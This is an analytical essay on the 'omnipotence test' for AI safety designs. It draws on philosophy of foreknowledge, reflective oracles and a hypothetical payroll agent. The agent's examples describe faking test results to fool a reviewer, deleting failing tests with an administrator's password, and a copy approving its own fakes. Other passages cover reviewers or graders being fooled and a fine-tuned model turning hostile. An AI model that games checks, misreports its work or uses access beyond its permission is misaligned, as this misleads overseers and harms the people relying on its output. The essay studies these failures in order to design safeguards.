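Wyeth and Hutter think a different version, reflective AIXI, deals with the problem better. It considers worlds whose programs can consult an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult it, and it can answer at random when giving any definite answer would make that answer false. The agent then belongs to the same class as the worlds it considers, so one of those worlds can contain it. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would treat the possibility of improving itself.

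### Deliberating about a foregone conclusion

Philosophers were arguing about agents who know their own future long before anyone proposed AIXI. In *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, Lee sets out Richard Taylor's argument against determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Taylor argues that we can deliberate about what we will do, but that we couldn't if it were possible to know beforehand what we will do. If determinism were true, such knowledge would be possible, so he concludes that determinism is false.

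Wolpert's first theorem casts doubt on the inference from determinism to foreknowledge, because a universe can be deterministic even if nobody in it can predict everything. The important claim for an all-knowing AI is that foreknowledge prevents deliberation.

Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that no perfectly rational agent could be omniscient. He accepts that people often know what they will do because they have decided to do it. The difficulty arises when the knowledge comes from somewhere else, such as a brain scan or an infallible oracle. If you were already certain on those grounds that you would mow the lawn, there would be no point in considering whether to. An AI could find such grounds in its own code, and an omniscient agent would have them for everything it did.

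Isaac Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), goes further and argues that probabilities for one's own options are useless in deliberation, so people who are deliberating should not even assign them. Suppose you prefer the $10 note to the $5 note, and somebody offers you a ticket that pays $100 if you take the $10. You should be willing to pay any price up to $100, since you can make sure you win. Normally, somebody who would pay at most $70 for a $100 ticket is 70% confident of winning. By that measure, you are certain to take the $10. But then the $5 note was never a real option for you, and there is no choice left for a theory of rational choice to evaluate.

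Wlodek Rabinowicz criticised this argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* As Levi reports the objection, somebody with any doubt about taking the $10 would be wary of paying $100 for the ticket, because they could at best break even. Levi replies that the buyer chooses the ticket and the note together, so there is no room for doubt. If the buyer can't control which note they take, they are predicting rather than deliberating.

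Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the arguments for Levi's side and suggests uses for the probabilities that Levi rejects. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price think that some of the disagreement is about words, and they propose a core of the view that they consider valid. Because the thesis is still in dispute, it would be rash to declare an omniscient AI impossible based on it. A program can also score its options and pick one whether or not philosophers would call that deliberating.

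### Nothing left to ordain

In the other half of Yudkowsky's supposition, the AI can directly ordain any outcome. Suppose it also knows every fact about the future, including that it will rain in London on Friday. It can't ordain a dry Friday, because then it would never have known that it was going to rain. The more of the future the AI knows, the less there seems to be for it to decide, and if it knows everything, it has nothing left to decide.

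Philosophers of religion have had the same argument about God. Kapitan (1997) argues in *Acting and the Open Future* that acting intentionally involves acquiring an intention, that this requires a sense that the future is open, and that nobody who knew the whole future could have that sense. If so, either no agent is omniscient or an omniscient being is "omni-impotent".

In *Omniprescient Agency*, Hunt (1992) rejects two of these steps. When he takes an umbrella on his way out, his act is intentional because it depends on his belief that it is raining, his wish to stay dry and his plan to buy his wife a gift. If the handle had merely caught in his pocket, he would have taken the umbrella unintentionally. It makes no difference when he acquired the intention, so a being that had always had its intentions could still act on them. He also denies that a choice is open only to somebody who doesn't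 know how it will turn out. *Omniscience and deliberation* (1984) similarly holds that even if God cannot deliberate, it doesn't follow that God cannot act intentionally.

The AI knows that it will not prevent rain on Friday, but as Hunt points out, this doesn't show that it lacks the power to. It might have the power and never use it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* explains a harder argument for the opposite view, theological fatalism. If an infallible being believed yesterday that you would do something tomorrow, you can't change what it believed, and you can't make it wrong. So it seems you can't do anything else. Some theologians reply that God exists outside time and therefore didn't believe anything yesterday. That reply doesn't apply to an AI that stores its beliefs in a computer.

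Whichever account of "can" is right, a program has to do something with a forecast of its own behaviour. Suppose a program must choose between pausing and acting, and we put a forecast of its choice into its memory before running the program. The forecast counts as knowledge only if it comes true.

| Rule in the program | What it does if the forecast is "pause" | What it does if the forecast is "act" | Forecasts that come true |
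|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, whatever the forecast | Pauses | Pauses | "Pause" only |
| Do what the forecast predicts | Pauses | Acts | Both |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | Acts | Pauses | Neither |

The program that always pauses causes no difficulty. It can know what it will do, and it passes the test.

The program that does the opposite can't know every fact without contradiction, whatever the laws of physics. The reviewer can't avoid the contradiction by changing the program's rule, because the test leaves the program as it is. Such rules can also have a practical use. Demski and Garrabrant suggest one as a way to make an agent experiment. If the agent is too sure which action it will take, it takes a different one.

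*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the broader claim that a free agent may sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about it. The table supports a narrower claim, because someone who knew which forecast was in the third program's memory could easily predict what it would do, provided they didn't replace that forecast with their own prediction.

The program that follows its forecast can know what it will do, but supposing that it knows everything doesn't determine what that is. It pauses if the facts include that it will pause, and acts if they include that it will act. Demski and Garrabrant note that a powerful predictor could control such an agent by choosing which prediction to reveal. The reviewer in the omnipotence test would be in the predictor's position. The facts about the future include whether the AI harms anybody, which is what the reviewer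 is trying to find out, so supposing that the AI knows literally all facts would force the reviewer to decide the verdict before starting.

Puzzles about omnipotence alone are easier to handle. The best known is whether an omnipotent being could make a stone so heavy that it couldn't lift it. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas held that omnipotence is the power to do whatever is logically possible. On that account, being unable to make the stone is no more a limit on omnipotence than being unable to make a square circle. Another reply is that an omnipotent being could make the stone and thereby give up its omnipotence. An AI that responds to unlimited power by suspending itself to disk gives up its power in much the same way, and Yudkowsky counts that as passing the omnipotence test.

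A restriction like the one Aquinas used might rescue omniscience too, if the AI knew only the facts it could consistently know. But the program that follows its forecast could consistently know either that it will pause or that it will act, so somebody would still have to decide which facts about the AI's own future to leave out.

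## Which versions of the supposition make sense

The omnipotence test needs a supposition that removes limits on the AI's capabilities from a safety argument, leaves the AI's program unchanged, and lets designers work out what the program would do. Several suppositions weaker than literal omniscience can do this without contradiction, and they expose different flaws.

A simplified payroll agent will show the differences. Its score depends only on how soon every test passes, not on whether people get the right pay. The agent has at most three options.

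| Option | What the agent needs | Score | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | Ordinary access | 3 | Right |
| Fake the test results | A way to get the fake past the reviewer | 5 | Wrong |
| Delete the failing test | The administrator's password | 10 | Wrong |

On an ordinary day the agent can't fool the reviewer and doesn't know the password, so it fixes the bug.

### A map that leaves out the agent's choice

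Suppose the designers give the agent an outcome map, a table that lists what would happen if the agent took each option open to it. The map contains no prediction of which option the agent will take, so the agent can read it, compare the outcomes and choose any option without making the map false.

If an engineer wired a lamp to contradict an AI's answer, the AI couldn't answer the engineer's question correctly. But its map would have one row for each answer, and both rows would be true whatever the AI said, so the AI would still know everything it needed to choose between the answers.

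*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines such a map formally. It starts with a program that simulates the agent's whole world, including the agent, then replaces the agent's output with an action a to get a version called W(a). In the paper's example, the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, so W(0) = $20 and W(1) = $15, and the agent takes action 0. The $15 comes from running the world with action 1 put in, so it doesn't depend on the logician's "if", which caused the five-and-ten problem.

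When the payroll agent has the full map, it deletes the test. The designers learn that the score is at fault, because it ranks both outcomes with wrong pay above the outcome with correct pay.

Adding a row for every possible outcome could imitate omnipotence, but some programs would then have no best option. For example, if an agent wants as much money as possible, then for every row there would be another that offers a dollar more. The supposition leads to a verdict only if the program's score has a maximum or the program has some rule for settling on an option.

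### The facts that designers keep from the AI

Yudkowsky also describes a narrower use for the test, which is to find any step in a safety argument where the designers have presumed that the AI must not learn a particular fact or gain a particular strategic option. To check such a step, designers only have to suppose that the AI knows that fact or has that option.

If the payroll agent's designers suppose only that it has found a way to fool the reviewer, they find that it would fake the test results. If they instead suppose only that it knows the password, they find that it would delete the test. Because each supposition changes a single premise, they know exactly which one failed.

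Such a list seldom leads to a contradiction, because a password doesn't depend on what the agent is about to choose. Facts that do depend on its choice need more care. Suppose the company relies on the agent not knowing which of its changes a second engineer will check, and she checks any change that affects more than three files. Whether she checks the next change depends on what the agent writes, so the designers can suppose that the agent knows her rule, but not that it knows in advance whether she will check.

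Engineers can also test this version on a real system, which they can't do with omniscience. They can copy the agent into a sealed environment, put a working password in its instructions and see what it does.

The weakness of a list is that designers can include only the premises they have noticed. If they overlook the other accounts that can delete tests, as the designers of the blacklisted agent did, they will leave those accounts' passwords off the list. The full outcome map would include a row for each account, so it could reveal premises that nobody wrote down, if somebody can work out what it contains.

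### Ever more capable agents

Designers could instead imagine a series of agents that run the same program, each with more facts, options or time than the one before, and work out what each agent would do. If every agent beyond some point is harmful, they judge the design harmful. No agent in the series knows everything, so the contradictions of omniscience don't arise.

The payroll agent begins with ordinary access and fixes the bug. Once it can fool the reviewer, it fakes the results, and once it has the password, it deletes the test. Further gains never bring it back to the honest fix, which still scores only 3. This version also shows that the trouble starts as soon as the agent is skilled enough to mislead one reviewer, well short of omnipotence.

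A series can also catch the overconfident AI doctor, which is safe at omniscience but dangerous at lower levels of knowledge.

The trend and the omnipotence test can disagree. Suppose a program waits until it knows every fact and then releases an untested drug. Every agent in the series lacks some fact, so they all wait harmlessly, but an omniscient agent would release the drug. Here the trend better predicts what a real system would do, because no real system will ever know every fact. The drug release is still a strange thing to find in a program, and the designers should ask why it is there.

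Working out what ten agents in the series would do doesn't prove what the eleventh would do. To judge the whole series, designers need an argument that covers every level of capability, such as "deleting the test always scores more than fixing the bug". Without one, their verdict depends on a forecast of how behaviour changes with capability. A series might also have no trend, if the program keeps switching between safe and harmful options as it learns more.

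### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

An outcome map is hard to fill in when the outcome depends on other programs that try to predict the agent. In Matching Pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player's program could predict the other's, no pair of definite choices would last. If the first chose heads, the second would choose tails, so the first would have chosen tails instead. The programs can't make these predictions by running each other's code, because each would keep running the other and neither would finish.

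In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini, trying to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned, considers what Westley would expect him to think.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano escape the regress with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that reflective AIXI relies on. Every question to it has the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" For machines that always finish with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

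1. If the probability is greater than p, it always answers "yes".
2. If the probability is less than p, it always answers "no".
3. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

A machine designed to contradict the oracle could ask it whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

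- If r is less than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer "yes", which would make r equal to 1.
- If r is greater than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer "no", which would make r equal to 0.
- If r is exactly 1/2, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

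The oracle therefore has to toss a fair coin. It still gives definite answers to other questions about the machine, always answering "yes" when asked whether the probability is greater than 0.4 and "no" when asked whether it is greater than 0.6. A program can halve the range with each question and find any machine's probability to within a thousandth in ten questions. The program can't find out how the coin will land, because the oracle tosses a new one each time a machine asks.

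Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow these rules for every such machine at once. Any table of how often the oracle answers "yes" to each question determines how often each machine outputs 1, and those frequencies determine which tables the rules allow. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one table is among those it allows.

This proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to build one. According to Wyeth and colleagues, an ordinary computer can approximate one such oracle. The computer's answers eventually come as close to the oracle's as you like, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

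An agent can use the oracle to choose between two options. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected values of options 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2, which it is exactly when option 1 is better. If $20 is worth 1 and $15 is worth 0.75, the probability is (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375. The oracle answers "no", and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more options can compare them in pairs.

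When several of these agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, meaning none could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time.

### What the payroll agent does with an oracle

Suppose the company replaces its human reviewer with a program, and both the program and the payroll agent can consult the oracle. With the password left out, the agent can only fix the bug or fake the results. The agent scores 5 for a fake if the reviewing program doesn't check it and 0 if it does. The reviewing program loses 1 point for each check and 4 for each fake it misses.

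If the reviewing program always checked, the agent would always fix the bug and the checks would be wasted, but if it never checked, the agent would always fake. So both must randomise, which each will do only if its two options are equally good. Let f be the probability that the agent fakes and c the probability of a check. The reviewing program's options are equally good when 1 = 4f, so f = 1/4. The agent's are equally good when 5(1 − c) = 3, so c = 2/5. The wrong pay goes out with probability 1/4 × 3/5, or 15%.

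The reviewing program has the exact odds that the agent will fake, but some fakes still get through. A smaller penalty for checking would help. If the penalty were half a point per check, the agent would fake only one time in eight. A safety argument that relies on the reviewing program being good at prediction would leave out the effect of this penalty.

The oracle's rules don't always determine a verdict. Suppose a program acts if the oracle answers that the program's probability of acting is greater than 1/2, and otherwise pauses. The rules allow that probability to be 0 (the program always pauses), 1/2, or 1 (it always acts). Cautious designers would have to consider every consistent oracle and reject the program if any of them led to harm.

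The oracle also can't supply every fact. It gives probabilities, not the results of coin tosses, and it can't determine in general whether a program will halt. If a program runs forever without consulting the oracle or producing an output, the oracle can answer as though the program had almost any probability of outputting 1.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, November 2025) uses reflective oracles in a broader theory of embedded agents. Its agent considers whole universes that contain it, and predicts both what it will observe and what it will do. The agent starts out uncertain about itself and its surroundings, and learns about both from experience. Like AIXI, it gives simpler possibilities more weight. Reflective oracles allow the universes it considers to contain other agents like it.

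Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with two identical copies of an AI in a prisoner's dilemma. To add numbers, suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

If the outcome map holds the other copy's choice fixed, defecting is better, because it scores 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But an agent that is 90% confident its copy will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

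Cooperation between copies can make an AI less safe. Suppose the company asks a copy of the payroll agent to review the agent's work. Faking the results scores 5 if the copy approves and 0 if it doesn't, while fixing the bug scores 3. The agent will fake the results if it thinks the chance of approval is above 60%. It may easily think so if it takes its own willingness to fake as a sign that its copy would approve. The self-predicting version can therefore expose the flaw in a safety argument that counts an AI and its copy as two independent safeguards. Designers could miss this dependence if they imagined making each copy powerful separately.

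The theory guarantees less about options the agent never tries. Meulemans and colleagues show that if the true universe is among those the agent considers, the agent's predictions converge to the truth about what happens. Its predictions about what would have happened if it had taken an untried option need not converge to the truth. An omnipotence test is largely about such options, so an outcome map suits it better unless other agents' predictions matter.

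### A planner with an explicit goal

Each of these suppositions has a clear meaning when the program contains an explicit goal. The goal stays the same, and a planner that can bring about any outcome chooses the one its goal ranks highest. A small error in the goal can then determine which outcome it chooses.

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees wants as many correct payslips as possible. Correct payslips are hard to count, so the programmers tell the planner to maximise the number of employees who don't complain.

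| Outcome | Correct payslips | Employees who don't complain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the bug alone | 900 | 900 |
| Fix the bug | 1,000 | 998 |
| Pay everybody the wrong amount and disable the complaints form | 0 | 1,000 |

In the second row, two people misread their payslips and complain about correct pay. While the planner can bring about only the first two outcomes, its score is off by at most 2 and it makes the right choice. Once the third outcome becomes available, that outcome scores two points higher than the next best, so the planner chooses it and nobody gets the right pay.

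An error that stays small for every outcome couldn't do this much damage. Let V(x) be the real value of an outcome x and S(x) the planner's score for it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e. If the planner picks x when the best outcome is y, then

V(x) ≥ S(x) − e ≥ S(y) − e ≥ V(y) − 2e.

The middle step holds because the planner picks the outcome with the highest score. So it loses at most 2e, even if it can choose any outcome. In the example, e is 2 for the first two outcomes but 1,000 for all three.

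An imperfect goal can pass the omnipotence test, but its errors have to stay small for outcomes nobody has thought of. This is difficult to check because designers can only compare V and S for outcomes they can describe.

### Turner's case against unlimited search

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that alignment researchers had made this problem harder than it needs to be by treating an unlimited search over plans as a good model of an intelligent agent. He criticised designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans and another part grades them. If the search covers every possible plan, it will find whichever one the grader overrates most. That plan might contain no useful work, only an argument that persuades the grader to give it full marks. Turner thought nobody could build a grader good enough to withstand this, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

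A milder version of the problem is the optimiser's curse. If you choose the plan with the highest estimated value, you tend to choose one you have overestimated. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and your errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three plans is overrated by about 0.8, the best-looking of a thousand by 3.2, and the best-looking of a million by 4.9. Errors that grow this slowly might be tolerable, but Turner argues that a large enough set of plans also contains some that fool the grader completely, which the bell curve doesn't account for.

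Turner compared two ways a mother might get her son to behave well at school. She could make him want whatever she would rate as hard work, or she could make him want to work hard. A clever enough boy who wanted high ratings would look for tricks that earned them without any work, but a boy who wanted to work hard would have no reason to, since the tricks wouldn't get any work done. Turner argued that realistic agents are more like the second boy. They consider a few plans, decide what to think about next, and avoid lines of thought they expect to mislead them. Their values influence their choices without having to be right about every conceivable plan.

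One reader objected that installing the right value could be as hard as building the right grader. Trainers who mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds might reward an AI for making pictures, and it would then pursue pictures without needing to fool anybody. Others pointed out that planning is useful, so people will build planners and somebody has to make them safe. One added that people search only a small range of ideas and still fall for scams or join cults. Turner answered that he objected to agents that aim for a high grade, not to planning itself, and that most scams involve somebody else trying to deceive the victim.

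How far Turner's objection applies to the omnipotence test depends on whether the program itself searches every possible plan. If it considers three plans and stops, a designer who imagines it comparing every possible plan is testing a different program. If it does search every plan for the highest grade, that search is part of the design, and the design should fail the test. Turner would agree, and he cited Arbital's non-adversarial principle, which includes the omnipotence test as a special case, to support his own argument.

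Omniscience also removes some of the errors that worried him. An AI that wants diamonds and knows what every plan would lead to can't mistake a persuasive argument for a plan that makes diamonds. It could still be wrong about what should count as a diamond, which is the error the reader who gave the pictures example had in mind.

### The same network, but omniscient

A neural network's weights are the billions of numbers that developers adjust when they train it. Designers can replace a planner's knowledge and keep its goal, but they may have no way to separate the two in a network, because the same weights help it to recall facts, use skills and favour one action over another.

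Two versions of the payroll agent both have the administrator's password. One estimates a 50% chance of getting caught if it deletes a test, and it would lose 20 points if caught, so deleting the test is worth 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. The other ignores the risk of getting caught but has a preference against deleting tests that subtracts 10 points, so deleting the test is also worth 0. Fixing the bug is worth 3, so both agents fix it.

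Now suppose each agent learns that nobody would catch it deleting the test. Deleting the test is now worth 10 to the first agent, so it deletes the test. The second agent still fixes the bug. But a trained network might have learned only that deleting tests is worth about 0, with nothing in its weights to show whether that value reflects a belief about the world or an aim. Then "the same network, but omniscient" describes both agents equally well, and the omnipotence test gives no single result.

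Designers could try to make the question definite by specifying how the network gets its knowledge. If they put facts in its input, the weights stay the same, but the network can use only what it can read and understand. If they connect it to a database that answers any question, the result depends heavily on which questions it asks. If they train it on the new facts, they change its weights and may change its aims, so a network that is harmless with the database could be harmful after training.

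People face a similar difficulty. In **[SEQ RERUN] Not Taking Over the World**, a discussion of Yudkowsky's December 2008 post, one commenter pointed out that utility functions aren't real models of how a brain works. The commenter couldn't say coherently what they would want an omnipotent power to do, so they couldn't be sure that a wish for omniscience would turn out as expected.

### Do aims survive as models improve?

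Some experiments suggest that developers can't assume a model's aims will stay the same when they train it on something new. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the model gave hostile or harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and in some of them it argued that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model wrote the same kind of code without becoming hostile in this way.

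A designer who imagined GPT-4o with one more programming skill and the same aims would have missed this change. The skill alone didn't determine the change, since the same code had different effects depending on why the user wanted it.

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues compared weaker and stronger language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words. Larger models chose more consistently, so a single ranking of outcomes fitted their choices better. Their preferences were also more like those of other large models. The consistency makes it more plausible to treat a capable model as having definite aims. But the growing similarity counts against assuming that these will be the aims of its weaker predecessor, because models with different preferences can become more alike only if some of those preferences change. Choosing between written descriptions is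 also very different from acting on a preference.

In 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error was systematic, as it would be if the model consistently pursued the wrong goal, and how much varied randomly between attempts. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the random share became. The effect of model size depended on the task, but in several experiments larger models' errors were more random than smaller models' errors. For a model whose errors vary this way, designers would have to work out a range of things it might do with unlimited options, since it might not do the same thing twice.

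None of these experiments tracked a single model's aims while only its capabilities grew. For a trained network, that may be impossible even in principle. Designers can still ask what a given network would do with the administrator's password in its input, because engineers can test this without changing the weights. A more capable version trained later would have different weights, so the engineers would have to run the experiment again.

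## How much of the test survives weaker assumptions about capability

Designers who can't say what a trained network would do with unlimited power may still be able to find out what it would do with a little more power than it has. Some of them may also believe that no AI will ever be much more capable than people, and want to know how much of Yudkowsky's argument still applies to them. That depends on which of these claims they have in mind:

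- **The search claim:** a program that searches for ways to do harm is badly built, even if it never finds any.
- **The guessing claim:** safety should not rest on guesses about what the system cannot do.
- **The pausing claim:** the system should pause when it detects an unvetted capability gain.

Yudkowsky presents all three as parts of a single way of thinking, but a critic can reject one and keep the others. We can see how much capability each one requires by weakening the supposition of omnipotence in steps until the AI has only the abilities its designers have measured.

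### From unlimited power to measured skill

If the AI is all-powerful, every bound on its capabilities fails, even a proven one such as the secrecy of a one-time pad. At this step, the guessing claim therefore covers proven bounds as well as guesses. The search claim and the pausing claim both hold.

Now suppose that the AI can do only what is physically possible. The safety argument can again use limits that follow from physics or mathematics, and the guessing claim covers only guesses, as its wording suggests. But it is not obvious what kind of power the AI still has. When Arbital readers voted on a claim containing the phrase "arbitrarily powerful", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) asked whether the phrase included a very stupid search with enormous computing power, or whether the search also had to be efficient. He thought that only an efficient search made sense if the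 claim was about what could physically exist, because any physical system probably has limited resources.

Go shows why the difference matters. No computer will ever win by examining every position, but AlphaGo won by ignoring most of them.

A weaker assumption is that the AI is more capable than its designers' upper estimate. Suppose the company scores skill at fooling reviewers on a scale. It thinks the agent is at 40 and almost certainly below 50, and the reviewer reliably catches fakes by any agent below 60. If the agent is really at 55, people still get the right pay despite the wrong estimate, but at 65 they don't. The designers have to decide how large an error to assume. If they allow an error of any size, they are back to assuming an AI limited only by physics. If they allow only a small one, they are checking their safety margin, as an engineer does with a bridge.

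*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) makes a version of the guessing claim that doesn't mention omnipotence. It considers systems much more capable than those of the time, and argues that if a solution depends critically on a system not knowing a discoverable fact, or on its inability to think of a particular strategy, people should consider the solution "unsatisfactory in the long term". The word "discoverable" excludes facts that no amount of cleverness would reveal, such as the contents of the one-time pad. "In the long term" leaves room for using such a solution in the meantime.

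Taylor and colleagues also explain why a modest improvement could cause trouble. A program trained to get a high score in a video game may play properly until it is good enough to find a glitch that gives it points for nothing, and then exploit the glitch and ignore the game. They conclude that improving a system can make it less likely to do what people care about.

Finally, suppose that the AI is exactly as capable as its designers have measured, and that they know this. They are no longer guessing, so the guessing claim doesn't apply. If the payroll agent can't fool the reviewer or find the password, people get the right pay even with the watched design. The agent still wastes electricity looking for a password it will never find, which shows that its score doesn't describe what the company wants, but the search does no damage.

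The pausing claim now depends on whether the agent's abilities can change. If somebody connects the agent to a new tool on Thursday, a measurement from Monday no longer shows the company what it can do. An agent that pauses until somebody measures it again keeps the company's information up to date. If its abilities could never change, the pausing rule would never apply.

| Supposition | Search claim | Guessing claim | Pausing claim |
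|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is all-powerful | Holds | Holds, and rules out even proven limits | Holds |
| It can do anything physically possible | Holds | Holds, except for proven limits | Holds |
| It is more capable than the upper estimate | Holds | Holds for any bound without a wide enough margin | Holds |
| It is exactly as capable as measured | Holds, but the search does no damage | Has nothing to forbid | Matters only if the AI's abilities can change |

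### What each claim needs

The search claim needs no assumption about capability, because it concerns what the programmers have told the computer to do. But it should cover only searches whose results the AI might use against the people it works for. Security companies deliberately run programs that search for ways into a customer's network and report them so that engineers can fix them, and that kind of search is not a bug.

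Even then, the search claim is demanding. The watched payroll agent looks for any way to make the tests pass, and some of those ways are harmful, even though it isn't trying to hurt anybody. The same is true of almost any planner that considers a wide range of options, so a designer who applied the claim strictly would have to reject most such planners.

The guessing claim requires only some doubt about the estimate. Someone can accept it and still think the estimate is probably right, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. How much doubt is reasonable depends partly on how well developers have judged their systems in the past.

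The pausing claim works for an AI of any capability, provided its detector is capable enough. Taylor and colleagues discuss the related problem of making a system recognize when its training data doesn't settle a question. They retell an old parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. It did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days. The network had learned to classify the pictures by brightness. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and would request clarification.

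Under certain assumptions, one existing method gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues consider this insufficient for systems in which a single error could be very damaging. If a detector had a 95% chance of catching each capability gain, and its errors were independent, it would have a 64% chance of missing at least one of twenty gains.

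### When is a repair worth its cost?

Under Yudkowsky's policy, designers should treat any dependence on a capability bound as a bug. A team with a limited budget still has to decide which bugs to repair. A simple rule is to make the repair if

p × H > C,

where p is the chance that the bound fails while the system is in use, H is the harm that would follow and C is the cost of the repair. If a false bound would cost the company $1 million and the chance of this is 2%, the expected loss is $20,000. A repair that costs $5,000 is worthwhile, and one that costs $50,000 isn't.

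Here p isn't the chance of omnipotence, but the chance that anything at all, however ordinary, makes the bound false.

Suppose a system has twenty safeguards, each with a 2% chance of resting on a false bound. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one safeguard fails is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If all twenty share one cause of failure, they fail together and the chance is 2%. They might share a cause if they all depended on the agent being unable to tell when somebody was watching it.

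A shared cause of failure can raise or lower the risk of harm, depending on how the safeguards are arranged. If any single failure leads to harm, the risk is lower when the safeguards fail together. But suppose the company arranges them in ten pairs, so that harm follows only if both safeguards in some pair fail. The probability of harm is then only 0.4% if the failures are independent, but still 2% if they share a cause. The table also includes a mixture, in which each safeguard has about a 1% chance of failing from a shared cause and a 1% chance of failing on its own.

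| How the bounds fail | Chance of harm if one failure is enough | Chance of harm with ten backed-up pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 33% | 0.4% |
| Half from a shared cause, half independently | 19% | 1.1% |
| All from a shared cause | 2% | 2% |

Suppose that one failure is enough to cause the harm, that the harm is again $1 million, and that a new design would remove all twenty bounds for $100,000. If the failures are independent, the expected loss is about $332,000, so the company should pay for the new design. If they share a cause, the expected loss is $20,000, so it shouldn't, though it might find a cheaper way to remove the cause.

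To decide whether to repair a single safeguard, the company should multiply the harm by the change in total risk and compare the result with the cost of the repair. Taken alone, each bound has an expected cost of $20,000, but repairing one safeguard is worth less than that. If the failures are independent, the repair lowers the total risk only from 33.2% to 31.9%, which is worth about $13,600, because one of the others might fail anyway. If the failures share a cause, the repair is worth nothing, because the other nineteen still fail together.

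Yudkowsky and others once argued online about both kinds of failure. He worried about an AI that rewrites its own code perhaps a billion times, with a small independent chance each time that its goals will change. Even if that chance were one in a hundred million, the goals would almost certainly change at some point. Another participant favoured several layers of protection, each fallible, because an AI would find it harder to defeat all of them than any one. Somebody replied that a superhuman AI would probably defeat every layer through a single weakness no human had thought of. If so, the shared cause is the more realistic case, and adding layers helps much less than the figure for independent pairs suggests.

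The rule becomes much stricter as the possible harm grows. A $100,000 repair is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10% when the harm is $1 million, or above 0.01% when the harm is $1 billion. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the chance of failure per trial is below 0.01%, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, all representative of real use. The rule and Yudkowsky's policy therefore lead to mostly the same decisions about catastrophes. Taylor and colleagues likewise aim for guarantees such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period, which they admit would seem extreme in most uses of machine learning.

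For smaller harms, the rule allows a company to leave a bug unfixed, and the same rule applies to pausing. If the whitelisted agent stops for five false alarms a week, and each takes $100 of an engineer's time, pausing costs $26,000 a year. That is worth paying to avoid an expected annual loss of $332,000, but not to avoid one of $20,000.

### Robustness to scale

Garrabrant's robustness to scaling up is close to the omnipotence test, but he describes it as one of three kinds of robustness. A design can lack it in a subtle way if builders restrict an AI so that the best way to reach its goal happens to have a side effect they want. A more capable AI may find a way around the restriction and reach its goal without the side effect.

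Robustness to scaling down means that a design's safety doesn't depend on the system being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. If its predictions are perfect, it never does anything those people would reject, but errors can multiply when one prediction depends on another, as when the AI predicts what one person would say about another's answer. If twenty predictions are each right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is 82%. At 95% each, it is 36%. Garrabrant doesn't expect such a system to keep working when it is less capable, but he thinks designers may be able to make it fail gracefully.

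A system is robust to relative scale if its safety doesn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful. In one of his examples, one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. Suppose the checker misses one bad plan in a thousand. If the first part produces ten bad plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. If the first part becomes powerful enough to produce ten thousand, at least one almost certainly will.

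The omnipotence test can be seen as an extreme test of relative scale. As one commenter pointed out, it makes the AI absurdly powerful but leaves civilisation as it is, even though civilisation has to help keep the AI on track.

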